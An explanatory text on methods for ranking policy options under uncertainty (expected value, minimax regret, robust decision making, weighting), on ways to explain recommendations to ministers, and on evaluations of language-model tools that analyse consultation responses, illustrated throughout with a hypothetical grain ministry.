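If p is the chance of a ban, the expected value in billions of dollars is 2(1 − p) + 9p, or 2 + 7p, for A and 6 − 5p for B. B therefore ranks above A only if p is below one third. At a 20% chance of a ban, B has an expected value of 5, A has 3.4 and C has 2.2. C never ranks first, because A does better with or without a ban.

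The UK government's *Green Book* warns that estimating such probabilities is often challenging and subjective. The switching value helps because the minister only needs to judge whether the chance of a ban is above or below a third, not whether it is 12% or 17%. If her experts' estimates range from 20% to 50%, though, she can't rank the options by expected value.

The method also requires a common unit, usually money, so somebody has put a monetary value on hunger. The *Green Book* gives national security as an example of a benefit that people generally can't express in money, and suggests using a switching value in such cases. In the grain example, A trails B by 1.6 billion dollars when the chance of a ban is 20%. If the figures leave out the value of not depending on foreign suppliers, a minister who prefers the reserve for that reason must believe that this independence is worth at least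 1.6 billion dollars. She can then judge whether it is worth that much.

A certain gain of 5 billion has the same expected value as a one-in-five chance of 25 billion with nothing otherwise. Ranking the two equally makes sense for an insurance company, which can average its results over thousands of policies. A government that faces one export ban can't do this, and it may reasonably accept a lower expected value to avoid the worst outcome.

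Changing assumptions one at a time can also miss combinations that change the ranking. B still wins if its benefit in a normal market falls from 6 billion to 5 billion and the chance of a ban stays at 20%. It also wins if the chance of a ban rises to 30% and its benefit stays at 6 billion. If both change together, A wins by 4.1 billion to 3.8 billion. With two assumptions an analyst can check every combination by hand, but a real model may have hundreds.

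### Minimax regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a way to choose without probabilities. An option's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best option for that future:

R(a, f) = max V(·, f) − V(a, f)

Here V(a, f) is the net benefit of option a in future f, and max V(·, f) is the highest net benefit of any option in that future. The analyst finds each option's greatest regret across all futures and recommends the option with the smallest one.

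| Option | Regret, normal market | Regret, export ban | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: grain reserve | 6 − 2 = 4 | 9 − 9 = 0 | 4 |
| B: import contracts | 6 − 6 = 0 | 9 − 1 = 8 | 8 |
| C: farm subsidies | 6 − 1 = 5 | 9 − 7 = 2 | 5 |

At a 20% chance of a ban, the government should sign import contracts if it ranks the options by expected value, but build a reserve if it ranks them by minimax regret. Both methods use the same estimates of what each option would do, so the choice of method decides the recommendation. An official who already wanted the reserve could get it by choosing minimax regret, and nobody would find an error in her arithmetic. It is safer to agree on the method before anyone sees the results.

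Minimax regret suits people who can't agree on probabilities and who fear being badly wrong. But A wins this comparison even if the chance of an export ban is one in a thousand, when choosing A would cost the country almost 4 billion dollars in expected value. The method also still depends on judgments about probability, because officials have to decide which futures to include. If they leave out the ban because they consider it too unlikely, they in effect give it a probability of zero, and B wins because only the normal market remains.

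When options are ranked by their greatest regret, adding one that ranks last can also change which of the others ranks first. Suppose someone adds option D, which leaves the food supply to private traders and brings a net benefit of 11 billion dollars in a normal market and a loss of 5 billion in a ban. D's greatest regret is 14 billion, so it ranks last. But the best result in a normal market is now 11 billion, which raises A's greatest regret to 9 billion, while B's stays at 8 billion. The recommendation moves from the reserve to the import contracts, although the results of A and B haven't changed. Adding D would not change the order of A and B if the options were ranked by expected value.

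Energy planners in Britain use this method and call it "least worst regret". *Decision making for future energy systems* (2020), available on the regulator Ofgem's website, covers concerns about this kind of analysis as one of its main topics.

### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed another approach for problems where people can't agree on probabilities. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed that planners ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the approach as using computers to make better decisions rather than better predictions.

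Robust decision making uses a series of steps rather than a single formula. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* explains that the analysis runs backward, starting from a proposed decision. Decision-makers first define their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then run a model thousands of times, each time testing a proposed policy in one plausible future. Next they look for conditions shared by the runs in which the policy does badly. People can then change the policy to deal with those conditions and test it again.

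The grain ministry's analysts might start with the import contracts and vary the length of a ban, the world price and the domestic harvest. They might find that the contracts fail mainly when a ban lasts over three months in a year of poor harvests. Someone could then suggest signing the contracts, building silos now, and filling them only if exporters start to restrict sales. Suppose this combination has a net benefit of 5 billion dollars in a normal market and 6 billion in a ban. Its greatest regret is 3 billion dollars, which is lower than A's, though it isn't the best option in either future. It also has the highest expected value when the chance of a ban is between one sixth and one half. An improved option like this is probably more useful to a ministry than a precise ranking of the old ones.

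In 2007 Israel got about 70% of its electricity from imported coal, and by 2009 it had found large gas fields offshore. *Natural Gas and Israel's Energy Future* (Popper, Berrebi and colleagues, 2009) examined how much the country should rely on gas by comparing four strategies for generating electricity across 1,400 possible futures to 2030. One was a conventional plan that aimed for the best result under a forecast. The other three could adapt to events and included energy conservation. Of these, one aimed for the lowest cost, one for a cautious mix with less gas, and one for as much gas as possible alongside renewables. The researchers counted how often each strategy stayed within acceptable limits for cost, greenhouse gas emissions and land use. The strategy with the most gas met the cost limit almost as often as the cheapest one and did at least as well as the others on emissions and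 land use.

The researchers then compared how four ways of supplying the gas performed in 5,000 possible futures. Israel could use only its own deepwater gas, or use that first and add imports of liquefied gas later. It could also develop both at once and draw mainly on one or the other. Relying mainly on imports saved the domestic reserves but was never the cheapest strategy. The researchers also simulated a one-year stop in all foreign pipeline supplies in 2025. They preferred the same strategy however likely they assumed such a stop to be.

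The choice among the other three strategies depended on how much liquefied gas would cost compared with domestic gas. If it cost more than about 1.75 times as much, using only domestic gas was likely to be cheapest. Otherwise, it was better to develop both sources at once and draw on the domestic gas first. Starting with domestic gas and adding imports later was "almost always running second best", so a planner who knew the ratio would almost never choose it. But Popper and colleagues judged it the most robust strategy for policymakers who were truly unsure of the ratio. They advised Israel to prepare for an import terminal but not to build it yet.

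The study compares strategies in a model, so it can't show that governments that plan this way get better results. RAND both developed the method and judged the outcome here. The limits also involve a value judgement. If the analysts only count how often a strategy stays within the cost limit, exceeding it by one dollar counts the same as exceeding it by a billion.

It is tempting to read the share of futures in which a plan succeeds as its chance of success. Groves, Syme and colleagues (2020), in *The Benefits and Costs of Decarbonizing Costa Rica's Economy*, warn against this. They tested the country's plan to reach net-zero emissions by 2050 in 3,003 futures, and it did well in the vast majority of them. But these futures came from ranges that the analysts chose. If they had added more futures with cheap, efficient petrol cars and fast economic growth, which is one of the conditions that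 threatened the plan, the share of successes would have fallen without any change in Costa Rica's prospects. The study also compared the plan only with having no plan, so it doesn't rank rival plans. (Two of its authors came from the environment ministry, which gave them an interest in the result.)

Governments seem to have made little use of such methods. Oxera's *Adaptive planning for pathways through uncertainty* cites a 2021 review by Stanton and Roelich that found only 37 case studies of planning under deep uncertainty for infrastructure. About half used robust decision making, and some 80% of the 37 described what planners could do with the methods rather than an actual application. Researchers are still extending the approach. For example, *Designing robust energy policy packages under deep uncertainty* (Rodriguez Matas, Wild and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its framework by using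 a large set of scenarios to assemble a package of energy policies for Spain.

### The dispute over weights

Critics of scoring object that numerical weights hide political choices. A cabinet that would argue for weeks over whether cheap bread matters more than safety from a blockade may accept a consultant's weight of 0.4 for each without discussion. The total score of 68 then looks like a measurement, and a minister can attribute the choice of import contracts to the computer.

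Defenders of weighting reply that a minister who chooses without explicit weights still trades cost against security, but nobody can see at what rate. Berrebi made this argument about the Israeli study in RAND's *Study Funded by Nazarian Family Foundation Analyzes Risks, Benefits to Israel* (2009), explaining that the team had given equal value to energy security, cost, emissions and land use. He said that other weights could give different results, and that the tools could show what each choice would imply.

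The grain example partly supports this reply. Suppose the finance ministry wants weights of 0.5 for cost and 0.3 for security, and the defence ministry wants the reverse. B beats A by 71.5 to 59 with the finance ministry's weights, and A beats B by 69 to 64.5 with the defence ministry's. The ministries can see that they both reject C and that they disagree about how much to pay for security. They could not easily have learned this from two long memos about food policy.

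Replacing the weights with money doesn't remove the politics. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, quotes a 2009 British government manual on this point. According to the manual, the valuations in a cost-benefit analysis also contain judgements about who should gain, but somebody made them at an earlier stage. The UK government's *Green Book* has an example in its formula for weighting benefits by income:

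weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

With an exponent of 1.3, a pound for households on half the national median income counts about two and a half times as much as a pound for households on the median. The exponent is a choice, and a different one could change which project ranks first.

The discount rate is also a kind of weight. It reduces the value of later costs and benefits, and so determines how much people in 2050 count compared with people today. Using the same forecasts of costs and benefits, Groves and colleagues put the net benefit of Costa Rica's plan at 52.2 billion dollars with a rate of 5% a year and 20 billion with a rate of 10%.

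Exposing the weights only helps if people look at them. The *Green Book* gives British officials detailed public guidance on calculating benefit-cost ratios and tells them that no single summary number is enough to judge an option. Yet HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that decision-making continued to put too much emphasis on these ratios.

The defenders' reply also doesn't cover omitted criteria. The grain ministry never scored the options on farm incomes. Suppose it adds this criterion with a quarter of the total weight, shrinks the other weights in proportion, and gives A 20 points, B 10 and C 95. C now comes first with about 57 points, while A and B have about 53 each. C had seemed hopeless because A beat it on the three criteria originally chosen. Leaving out farm incomes gave them a weight of zero, but a farmer who reads the published weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 may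 not notice the omission.

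## What a decision-maker must be shown to inspect a recommendation

A minister usually reads the page or two that her officials give her rather than the spreadsheet behind a recommendation, so the faults she can notice depend largely on what those pages contain. The hypothetical grain ministry could show its minister the rules that the system applied, a comparison with the next-best option, the changes that would reverse the result, how much each input contributed to it, or an argument that she can dispute step by step. Each of these answers a different question and leaves something out.

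### Rule traces

A rule trace lists the rules that a system applied and the facts that triggered them. De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen (2022), in *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI*, describe it as the first type of explanation that expert systems offered. Suppose the grain ministry has a rule base with three rules:

1. If two countries supply over 60% of grain imports, then the country depends on few suppliers.
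2. If the country depends on few suppliers and its stocks cover less than 90 days, then it is vulnerable to an export ban.
3. If the country is vulnerable to an export ban and has empty silos, then recommend a state reserve.

Two countries supply 72% of the imports, stocks cover 55 days, and the silos are empty, so all three rules apply and the system recommends a reserve.

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics, let users trace its chain of reasoning in two directions. A doctor could type HOW to see which rules had led to a conclusion. When the program requested a fact, the doctor could type WHY to see which rule needed it and what that rule would help establish.

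If an official asks the grain system how it arrived at the reserve, it shows her rule 3 and its two conditions. If she asks how it established that the country is vulnerable, it shows her rule 2 and the stock figure of 55 days. She may know that this figure leaves out the stocks of private millers. If those bring the total to 100 days, rule 2 no longer applies and the system has no grounds for recommending a reserve. When the system asks another official for the size of the stocks, he can ask why it needs that figure. It shows him rule 2 as well, so he learns that his answer will help decide whether the country counts as vulnerable.

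Neither official can find out why the threshold is 90 days, because the trace doesn't record the reason. An expert may have chosen it because replacement cargoes take up to three months to arrange, or somebody may have copied it from the International Energy Agency, whose members have to hold 90 days' worth of oil imports.

The computer scientist William Swartout ran into this problem around 1980 with a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The program lowered the dose for patients with high blood calcium and could report that it had done so, but it couldn't explain the reason, which is that high calcium and digitalis both make dangerous heart rhythms more likely. The programmers had used this knowledge to write the rule but left it out of the program, which could run without it. Swartout argued that a trace shows which rules fired but can't show why they are sound.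 He then stored the medical principles as well, had a second program derive the advice from them, and kept a record of the derivation.

A ministry can get some of the same benefit more cheaply by linking each rule in the trace to its entry in the knowledge base, with the source, the conditions and any dissent. These links wouldn't reveal options that nobody wrote a rule for. The import contracts, for example, don't appear in this trace, and an official who reads only the trace has no reason to think of them.

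### Comparing the winner with the runner-up

A minister who asks "Why the import contracts?" usually has an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers the fuller question, "Why B and not A?", by giving only the differences between the two options. With the grain ministry's weighted scores, an analyst subtracts A's score from B's on each criterion and multiplies the result by the weight:

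| Criterion | Weight | B's score minus A's | Effect on B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.4 | 80 − 40 = 40 | +16 |
| Security | 0.4 | 45 − 90 = −45 | −18 |
| Speed | 0.2 | 90 − 60 = 30 | +6 |
| Total | | | +4 |

The largest single difference counts against the recommended option. A briefing that read "We recommend the contracts because they are cheaper and quicker" would be true but could mislead the minister. The table shows that she would be giving up a lot of security for savings and speed that only just outweigh it.

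The same subtraction works for expected values. If the chance of an export ban is 20%, the normal-market case adds 3.2 billion dollars to B's expected value relative to A's and the ban case subtracts 1.6 billion, so B's expected value is 1.6 billion higher.

The answer depends heavily on which option B is compared with. Compared with the farm subsidies, B gains 20 points on cost and 14 on speed and loses 10 on security, so it leads by 24 and the choice looks easy. An official who favours the contracts could present only that comparison without saying anything false. The ministry should therefore always compare the winner with the runner-up and with any option the minister is known to prefer.

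Subtraction also removes whatever the options have in common. If the scores for A and B are both based on assumed population growth of 1% a year, an error in that assumption may not show up in the comparison, even though it could mean that neither option provides enough grain.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if her income had been 2,000 dollars higher. De Bruijn and colleagues described algorithms that search for such changes automatically, and considered them promising but not yet ready for large-scale use.

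The grain ministry's switching values are counterfactuals too. B loses its lead over A if its security score drops from 45 to 35, its cost score from 80 to 70, or its speed score from 90 to 70. A switching value is much more useful to a minister when it is shown with the score's plausible range. A program that looks for the smallest change would rank the security and cost changes equally, since each is 10 points. But if suppliers have already quoted firm prices and experts' estimates of security range from 30 to 60, the cost score is unlikely to move, while the security score could easily be wrong.

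The list should also include combined changes, since B's lead disappears if its cost and security scores each drop by just 5 points.

A drawback of counterfactuals is that they show everyone with an interest in the outcome which number to try to change. A company that builds silos would learn from the list that it only has to persuade the experts to lower B's security score by 10 points. This risk is a reason to record the experts' estimates before anyone calculates what would reverse the result, but it doesn't justify keeping the list secret.

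### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a result among the inputs. It is most common with black-box models. A popular method uses an idea that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out the gains of a joint venture. The analyst starts from a baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and notes how much each switch changes the result. Because the order matters, an input's share is the average over all possible orders:

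φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where S is the set of inputs that come before input i in a given order, and v is the model's output when those inputs have their actual values and the rest stay at the baseline.

Suppose a black-box model predicts that bread prices will rise by 10% in a normal year, by 20% if the domestic harvest fails, by 30% if exporters ban sales, and by 70% if both happen. Both have happened, and the ministry wants to know where the extra 60 percentage points come from. If the analyst changes the harvest from normal to failed first, that adds 10 points and the ban then adds 50. If she introduces the ban first, it adds 20 points and the failed harvest then adds 40. Averaging over the two orders gives the harvest a share of (10 + 40) ÷ 2 = 25 points and the ban a share of (50 + 20) ÷ 2 = 35. Ten inputs would have more than 3.6 million orders, so software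 usually samples the orders or uses a shortcut.

A minister who reads "export ban: 35 points" will probably think that lifting the ban would reduce the rise from 70% to 35%. According to the model, lifting it would reduce the rise to 20%. Half of the 60 points arise only because the two events coincide, and the method splits those equally between them. The calculation is correct, but it divides a prediction between the events, and the minister wanted to know what would happen if she acted.

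Attribution shows how much each input contributed to a model's prediction, but not what would happen if someone changed that input. Suppose a model predicts which districts will run short of bread, relying mainly on the number of food-aid offices, because the ministry opened those offices where shortages were common. The attribution would correctly give the offices the largest share, but closing them to prevent shortages would make things worse. To learn what an action would do, the ministry needs evidence about causes, such as an experiment or a causal model it has reason to believe.

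Attributions can also be hard to read. De Bruijn and colleagues point out that the more advanced explanation methods are themselves machine-learning models, and that experts have to interpret their output. So the minister may depend on a specialist to understand the explanation.

### Arguments that people can dispute

A minister may accept all the arithmetic and still dispute the facts or the government's aim. PARMENIDES, a web tool from the University of Liverpool, presents a proposed action as an argument and collects objections to its individual parts. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006) designed it for governments that want to justify a policy to citizens, but a cabinet could question its own advisers in the same way.

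The tool uses a fixed pattern of argument with five parts, which extends a pattern by the philosopher Douglas Walton. Atkinson, in *Computational Support for Public Debate and Policy Justification*, lists 16 critical questions that people can raise against it. The prototype dealt with the question of whether Britain should join an invasion of Iraq, as of early 2003, and gave a hypothetical government justification. One strand of it looks like this, with a selection of the questions:

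| Part | In the Iraq debate | Questions that challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Saddam Hussein has weapons of mass destruction and will not disarm voluntarily | Is this true? |
| Action | Invade Iraq | Is it possible? Does it rule out something better? |
| Consequences | The weapons are gone; soldiers and civilians have died | Would the invasion have these consequences? Could something else achieve them? |
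| Goal | An Iraq without the weapons | Would the invasion bring this about? Is there another way to reach it? |
| Value | World security | Does the goal serve this value? Does the invasion harm it, or some other value? |

The pattern separates consequences from goals because an action also has effects that nobody wants, such as the casualties here. It separates goals from values because people can want the same thing for different reasons.

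A second argument for the invasion was that Saddam Hussein's regime was oppressive and that invading would promote human rights by restoring democracy. Atkinson, in *Value-Based Argumentation for Democratic Decision Support*, treats the two arguments as rivals even though both favour invasion. She recalls that the British government's official reason for going to war was the weapons, while critics suspected that it wanted regime change, which would have been illegal under international law. Someone who accepts one argument may well reject the other.

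Users read the justification but never see the pattern itself. Those who disagree go through a series of screens, mostly ticking boxes. The first screen covers the values, and anyone who rejects all of them leaves the debate there, on the reasoning that too little common ground remains. The following screens cover whether the consequences would serve the values, whether the invasion would have those consequences, whether another action would do as well, and finally whether the facts are right. A user who doesn't believe the weapons exist can tick "Not applicable" on the question of whether an invasion would remove them. Afterwards, users can build their own case from up to six facts, an action, up to six consequences and up to six reasons.

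The web version is simple because an earlier version failed with casual users. Atkinson and colleagues had distinguished 15 ways to attack a justification, with 34 variants, and the earlier version let users choose among them. Casual users found picking the right attack almost as hard as writing a clear objection from scratch. The web version asks directly about only six of the 15 and assumes, among other things, that the proposed action is possible. That assumption seems risky for a government's internal use, because plans do fail for lack of ships, staff or money.

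The tool's main advantage over a simple yes or no is that it shows the government what people object to. Cartwright and Atkinson's *Political Engagement Through Tools for Argumentation* contrasts it with a petition to repeal Britain's ban on hunting with dogs, which gathered 43,867 signatures. The petition gave several reasons, from rural livelihoods to a neglected government enquiry, and nobody could tell which of them any signatory believed. Likewise, when a minister initials a briefing that gives five reasons, nobody can tell which of them the minister accepted.

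The Liverpool researchers also proposed ways to work out which arguments survive objections. A user might suggest giving weapons inspectors more time, to promote public trust in the facts. In Atkinson's scheme, anyone who ranks public trust above world security would then consider the case for invasion defeated. This is a sensible way to handle disagreements about values, because it shows which ranking leads to which action. She handles disagreements about facts less convincingly. An objection like "Iraq has no such weapons" defeats the argument only if enough users share it, and she suggests that the government might set the threshold. But whether Iraq had stockpiles did not depend on what the public believed in 2003, and inspectors later found none. A ministry that borrows this method should settle factual objections with evidence, and somebody other than the proposal's author should decide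 when the evidence is good enough.

Later tools from the same group added a model of how other people react. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Wyner illustrate this with speed cameras in *Using Argumentation to Structure E-Participation in Policy Making*. If drivers slow down and this prevents accidents, the cameras save lives and increase respect for the law. If drivers keep speeding and pay the fines, the cameras only bring in money. The cameras intrude on privacy in both cases. Teaching people to drive better could save lives even if they don't slow down, but it would exceed the budget. One tool presents the government's case and collects objections, and another lets citizens assemble a proposal and then shows them objections to it. The government still decides which circumstances are relevant, and building the model takes considerable time and expertise.

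There is little evidence from users. Atkinson and colleagues said they were satisfied that the public could use PARMENIDES, but reported no figures. In Cartwright and Atkinson's hunting example, eight users rejected a statement that two accepted. Large field tests were still being planned. Bench-Capon and colleagues mention some small evaluations in which people liked the system's aims and found it easy to learn, but wanted to make their own proposals. Bench-Capon and colleagues still called both tools research prototypes that needed a trial on a live policy issue.

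Tests of a different argument tool support a similar conclusion. *Evaluation of an Argument Visualisation Platform by Experts and Policy Makers* (Tambouris, Dalakiouridou and colleagues, 2011) suggests that such software is most relevant when officials are analysing a complex topic and forming a policy. In *Citizens’ Evaluation of an Online Argument Visualisation Platform for eParticipation*, most users found the tool understandable and would use it again, though its logic frustrated some. Users may like a tool without being able to spot a bad argument with it, and only experiments can show whether explanations improve decisions.

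Arguments used as explanations also rarely include quantities, so a minister could learn that the grain contracts promote affordability without learning that they lead by 4 points out of 100. Nor do arguments need to reflect how the option was chosen, since anyone can write a five-part justification for an option that a formula has already picked.

### When the public rejects the explanation

De Bruijn and colleagues doubt that explanations will win acceptance for algorithms in politically contested areas. They discuss three systems that make or support decisions about individuals: SyRI, which searched linked Dutch government databases for possible fraud; a British tool that sorted visa applications by how much scrutiny they needed; and American software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. All three met with public resistance, though they were meant to make decisions more objective.

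Their central argument is that governments often use algorithms on wicked problems, which have several defensible answers. An algorithm gives only one answer, and even a perfect explanation of how it was reached gives opponents no reason to accept it. Someone also has to simplify the algorithm for the public, and others can dispute how that person does it. If the system keeps learning, its explanations may soon be out of date. Explaining individual decisions can also fail to address the main objection. An official might justify each visa decision separately, and critics would still object that the sorting gives white applicants a faster route.

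If a decision has little impact and is uncontested, people hardly care how it is explained, and simple rules are usually enough. If the impact is high and the issue is politicised, opponents will always find a reason to distrust the explanation, however good it is. An uncontested decision can become politicised, since a person who loses a subsidy has a motive to attack the whole policy.

De Bruijn and colleagues propose seven remedies, which they want governments to combine:

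- Decision-makers explain their decision and not just the algorithm. A judge, for example, can't justify a ruling by citing a risk score.
- Interested parties help to choose the variables and the scope of the algorithm.
- The agency publishes how it designed the algorithm, who took part and how they handled disagreements. Experts can add a leaflet about risks and proper use, like the one in a packet of medicine.
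- Regulators or review committees get the authority to audit algorithms.
- The agency runs competing algorithms on independently collected data, and a person takes over when they disagree.
- Designers state which values they want to protect and test whether the algorithm respects them.
- Professionals judge some cases on their own, so that the agency can compare their answers with the algorithm's and learn from the differences.

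Several of these remedies would suit national policy. The grain ministry could ask two teams to score the options separately, using different data. If both ranked the contracts first, the ministry could be slightly more confident in that result, although de Bruijn and colleagues concede that competing algorithms can all be wrong. Egypt's customs team came close to the second remedy when it kept going back to the ministries that the tariffs affected.

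The evidence for the general claim is weaker than the argument. The three cases were chosen to illustrate failure, so they can't show how often explanations fail. They probably don't show explanations failing at all, because the article describes all three systems as black boxes, and the American formula was a trade secret. A court in The Hague stopped SyRI in 2020 partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. People may have resisted these systems partly because nobody had explained them properly.

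The article also measures explanations by whether the public trusts the result, but a minister needs them to find out whether the advice is good. An explanation that leads her to distrust a bad recommendation has therefore succeeded.

### A one-page template and a test

No agreed format exists for explaining a policy recommendation. Papadakis and colleagues wrote in 2024 that explainable AI was still in its infancy in policymaking, and that people were still debating what makes a good explanation. The following page combines the forms above for the grain ministry. The scores come from the earlier example and, like the other details, are invented.

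| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Sign long-term import contracts (68 points). Runner-up: state grain reserve (64). Third: farm subsidies (44). |
| Main reasons | Compared with the reserve, the contracts gain 16 points on cost and 6 on speed, and lose 18 on security. |
| Switching values | The reserve comes first if the weight of security rises from 0.40 to 0.45 at the expense of cost, or if the contracts' security score is below 35. We used 45; the experts' estimates range from 30 to 60. |
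| Choice of method | Minimax regret favours the reserve. Expected value favours it if the chance of an export ban is above one third. |
| Weakest evidence | The security score of 45. It rests on four interviews about whether suppliers would honour contracts during a ban, and we found no past case to check it against. |
| Dissent | The defence ministry wants weights of 0.5 for security and 0.3 for cost, which would put the reserve first by 69 to 64.5. |
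| What was left out | Farm incomes. With a quarter of the total weight, they would put the subsidies first. We also did not score a combination of contracts and standby silos. |

The main reasons have to be a faithful explanation, so the authors must take them from the calculation itself.

The weakest evidence listed on the page should be the most doubtful figure that could change the ranking, even if other figures are more doubtful. For example, the minister doesn't need to know that the experts may have guessed the subsidies' speed score of 20, because even a score of 100 would bring the subsidies to only 60 points and leave them in third place.

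The last row is the hardest to fill in, because the drafters can't list what they haven't thought of. The ministry could show a draft to people who would bear the costs, such as farmers or bakers, and ask them what is missing.

Before the page goes to the minister, the ministry can test whether an official who did not build the system can find the assumption that would reverse the recommendation. The tester covers the rows on switching values, method and dissent, then gives the official an hour with the rest of the page and the system. If she can't find the assumption, the minister has little chance of finding it in a busy week.

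The tester then uncovers the rows, and the official checks them by entering the changes herself. If she lowers the contracts' security score to 34, their total should fall to 63.6 and the reserve should move into first place. If it doesn't, either the page is wrong or the ranking depends on something the page omits, and the builders need to find out which before anyone signs a contract.

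## Gathering and summarising evidence with language models

The most doubtful figure on the grain ministry's page was the contracts' security score, which rested on four interviews about whether suppliers would deliver during an export ban. Better evidence may well exist in trade reports, court rulings on broken contracts and letters from importers. But if the ministry collected 4,000 such documents, nobody would have time to read them. A language model could go through them overnight and pick out what they contain about past bans. (Asking it which option to choose is a different task, with different risks.)

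Officials collect documents, a program retrieves relevant passages, and a model then identifies themes, assigns documents to them and writes a summary with citations. Information lost at one step is missing from all later steps, and the finished summary reads just as smoothly without it.

Most of the measured results come from public consultations, in which a government invites comments on a proposal and officials sort the answers. Consult, a tool from the British government's Incubator for AI, uses language models to sort these answers. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector in about two hours for £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results.

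These are the government's own figures, from an announcement promoting the tool. Twenty-two hours works out at about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. In a later test of Consult, reviewers spent a median of 19 seconds on each response. At that pace, 22 hours is enough to review about 4,200 responses, or one in twelve.

### Collecting documents and retrieving passages

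The Independent Water Commission (2025) reported that its water review received 50,114 responses. Of these, 48,345 came through campaigns by groups such as Surfers Against Sewage, and only 1,769 came through the consultation website, email or post. Any percentage of all responses would therefore mostly describe campaign supporters.

The commission's policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities. This was sensible, because one water company's evidence about its pipes may matter more than a thousand identical emails. The commission considered two campaigns, with 4,146 responses between them, separately because they did not follow the questionnaire. It merged answers from the other two campaigns only where the questions matched. So the figure of 50,000 probably overstates what Consult contributed to the main analysis.

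A collection can also lack documents in other languages, scans that the software can't read, and the views of people who didn't write in. Readers can't see these gaps in a summary, so they need a table of how many documents came from each source and how many failed to load. If the grain ministry's table shows nothing from the country's second-largest supplier, an official can ask why.

When documents are too long for a model to process at once, a retrieval program selects passages for it. The program cuts the documents into passages of a few hundred words and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and gives the model the closest passages, perhaps 20. If 60 passages are relevant, at least 40 are left out. The program may rank a relevant ruling too low because the ruling calls an export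 ban an "act of state". It may also retrieve a passage reporting that suppliers kept delivering but miss the next one, which explains that the ban had exempted them.

Before the search, an official who knows the subject can list 20 documents it should find. If it finds only 14, it has found 70% of the list. It has probably found a smaller share of the relevant documents she doesn't know, since well-known documents tend to use the standard terms.

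Consultation tools process every response, whereas officials sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses to a very large consultation. Models can overlook material in the middle of long inputs, so the British transport ministry's Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) splits responses into batches and shuffles them.

### Extracting themes

The transport ministry built CAT with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Several model runs independently list themes from the same responses, and a further step merges similar themes. CAT also lists rare points that might matter for policy. Officials then read a random sample of responses and correct the list. Consult works similarly, and a policy team can add, edit or remove themes.

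The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compares CAT's themes with 165 themes that people had identified in responses to 11 questions without seeing CAT's output. CAT found 124 of the 165 (75%), ranging from 57% to 85% by question. Half of CAT's themes matched none of those people had identified. Because another language model did the matching, the department can't tell whether people had overlooked these themes or thought them unimportant, or whether the models had invented them.

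In live consultations, CAT's first list contained 90% of the themes on the reviewers' final list. But the reviewers started from CAT's list, so this figure partly depends on how willing they were to change it.

The department also modelled how many responses reviewers should read, and arrived at 120 for a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, each present in at least 5% of responses. A rough calculation supports this figure. The chance that 120 random responses miss a theme present in 5% of all responses is 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2%. With 15 such themes, the chance of missing at least one is about 3%. However, a sample of this size would miss a point made in one response out of a thousand 89% of the time, so it is almost useless for checking rare points.

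Another warning sign is a high share of responses that fit no theme. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which tested Consult on a consultation about disability benefits, reviewers marked 4.5% of responses "None of the above". The Incubator reasonably concludes that the list had missed no common theme, but a list of very vague themes would also produce a low figure.

Somebody also has to decide how finely to divide the themes. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, summarises a study in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of Cambridge University compared four ways of analysing 63 United Nations documents on AI:

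| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts read the documents | The standard for depth, including assumptions that the texts leave unstated | Slow |
| A statistical model groups words that occur together | 14 rough topics | No quotations to check |
| An analyst works with a customised version of GPT-4 and a written protocol | 713 codes (labels for passages), each with a quotation; the researchers built 12 themes from them | Spurious output and uneven obedience to instructions |
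| A script sends each document to a GPT model | 473 codes with quotations, and 57 overlapping themes | Someone must merge the themes |

The researchers needed two more passes, using criteria they wrote themselves, to reduce the scripted method's 57 themes to nine, so the method was less automatic than it looked. They argue that whoever writes such criteria decides which themes exist. In the grain ministry, a rule that merged "suppliers broke contracts" with "ships arrived late" into "delivery problems" would hide what the ministry wanted to know.

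Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing a method. All four methods covered the same core areas, such as human rights and security, but differed in cost, speed, depth and human control. How much each matters depends on the institution. For example, a ministry that isn't allowed to send its documents to a commercial company can't use either GPT method, although only these were both fast and able to provide quotations. Turobov and Coyle recommend having an analyst work with a model by default, and think institutions will still have to choose between methods as models improve. They seem right that better models won't settle questions of confidentiality and responsibility. But a ministry that counted each method's errors on its own documents would have at least one technical reason to prefer a method.

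### Assigning responses to themes

Evaluators usually measure this step by an F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the tool's themes that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct themes that the tool found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a reviewer assigns themes A, B and C to a response and the tool assigns A and B, precision is 1, recall is two thirds and F1 is 0.8. The evaluators average the scores over all responses.

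Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The main results for both tools are:

| Test | Tool compared with people | People compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish consultation | 0.76 | – |
| Consult, water review | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups) | 0.74 |
| Consult, disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |
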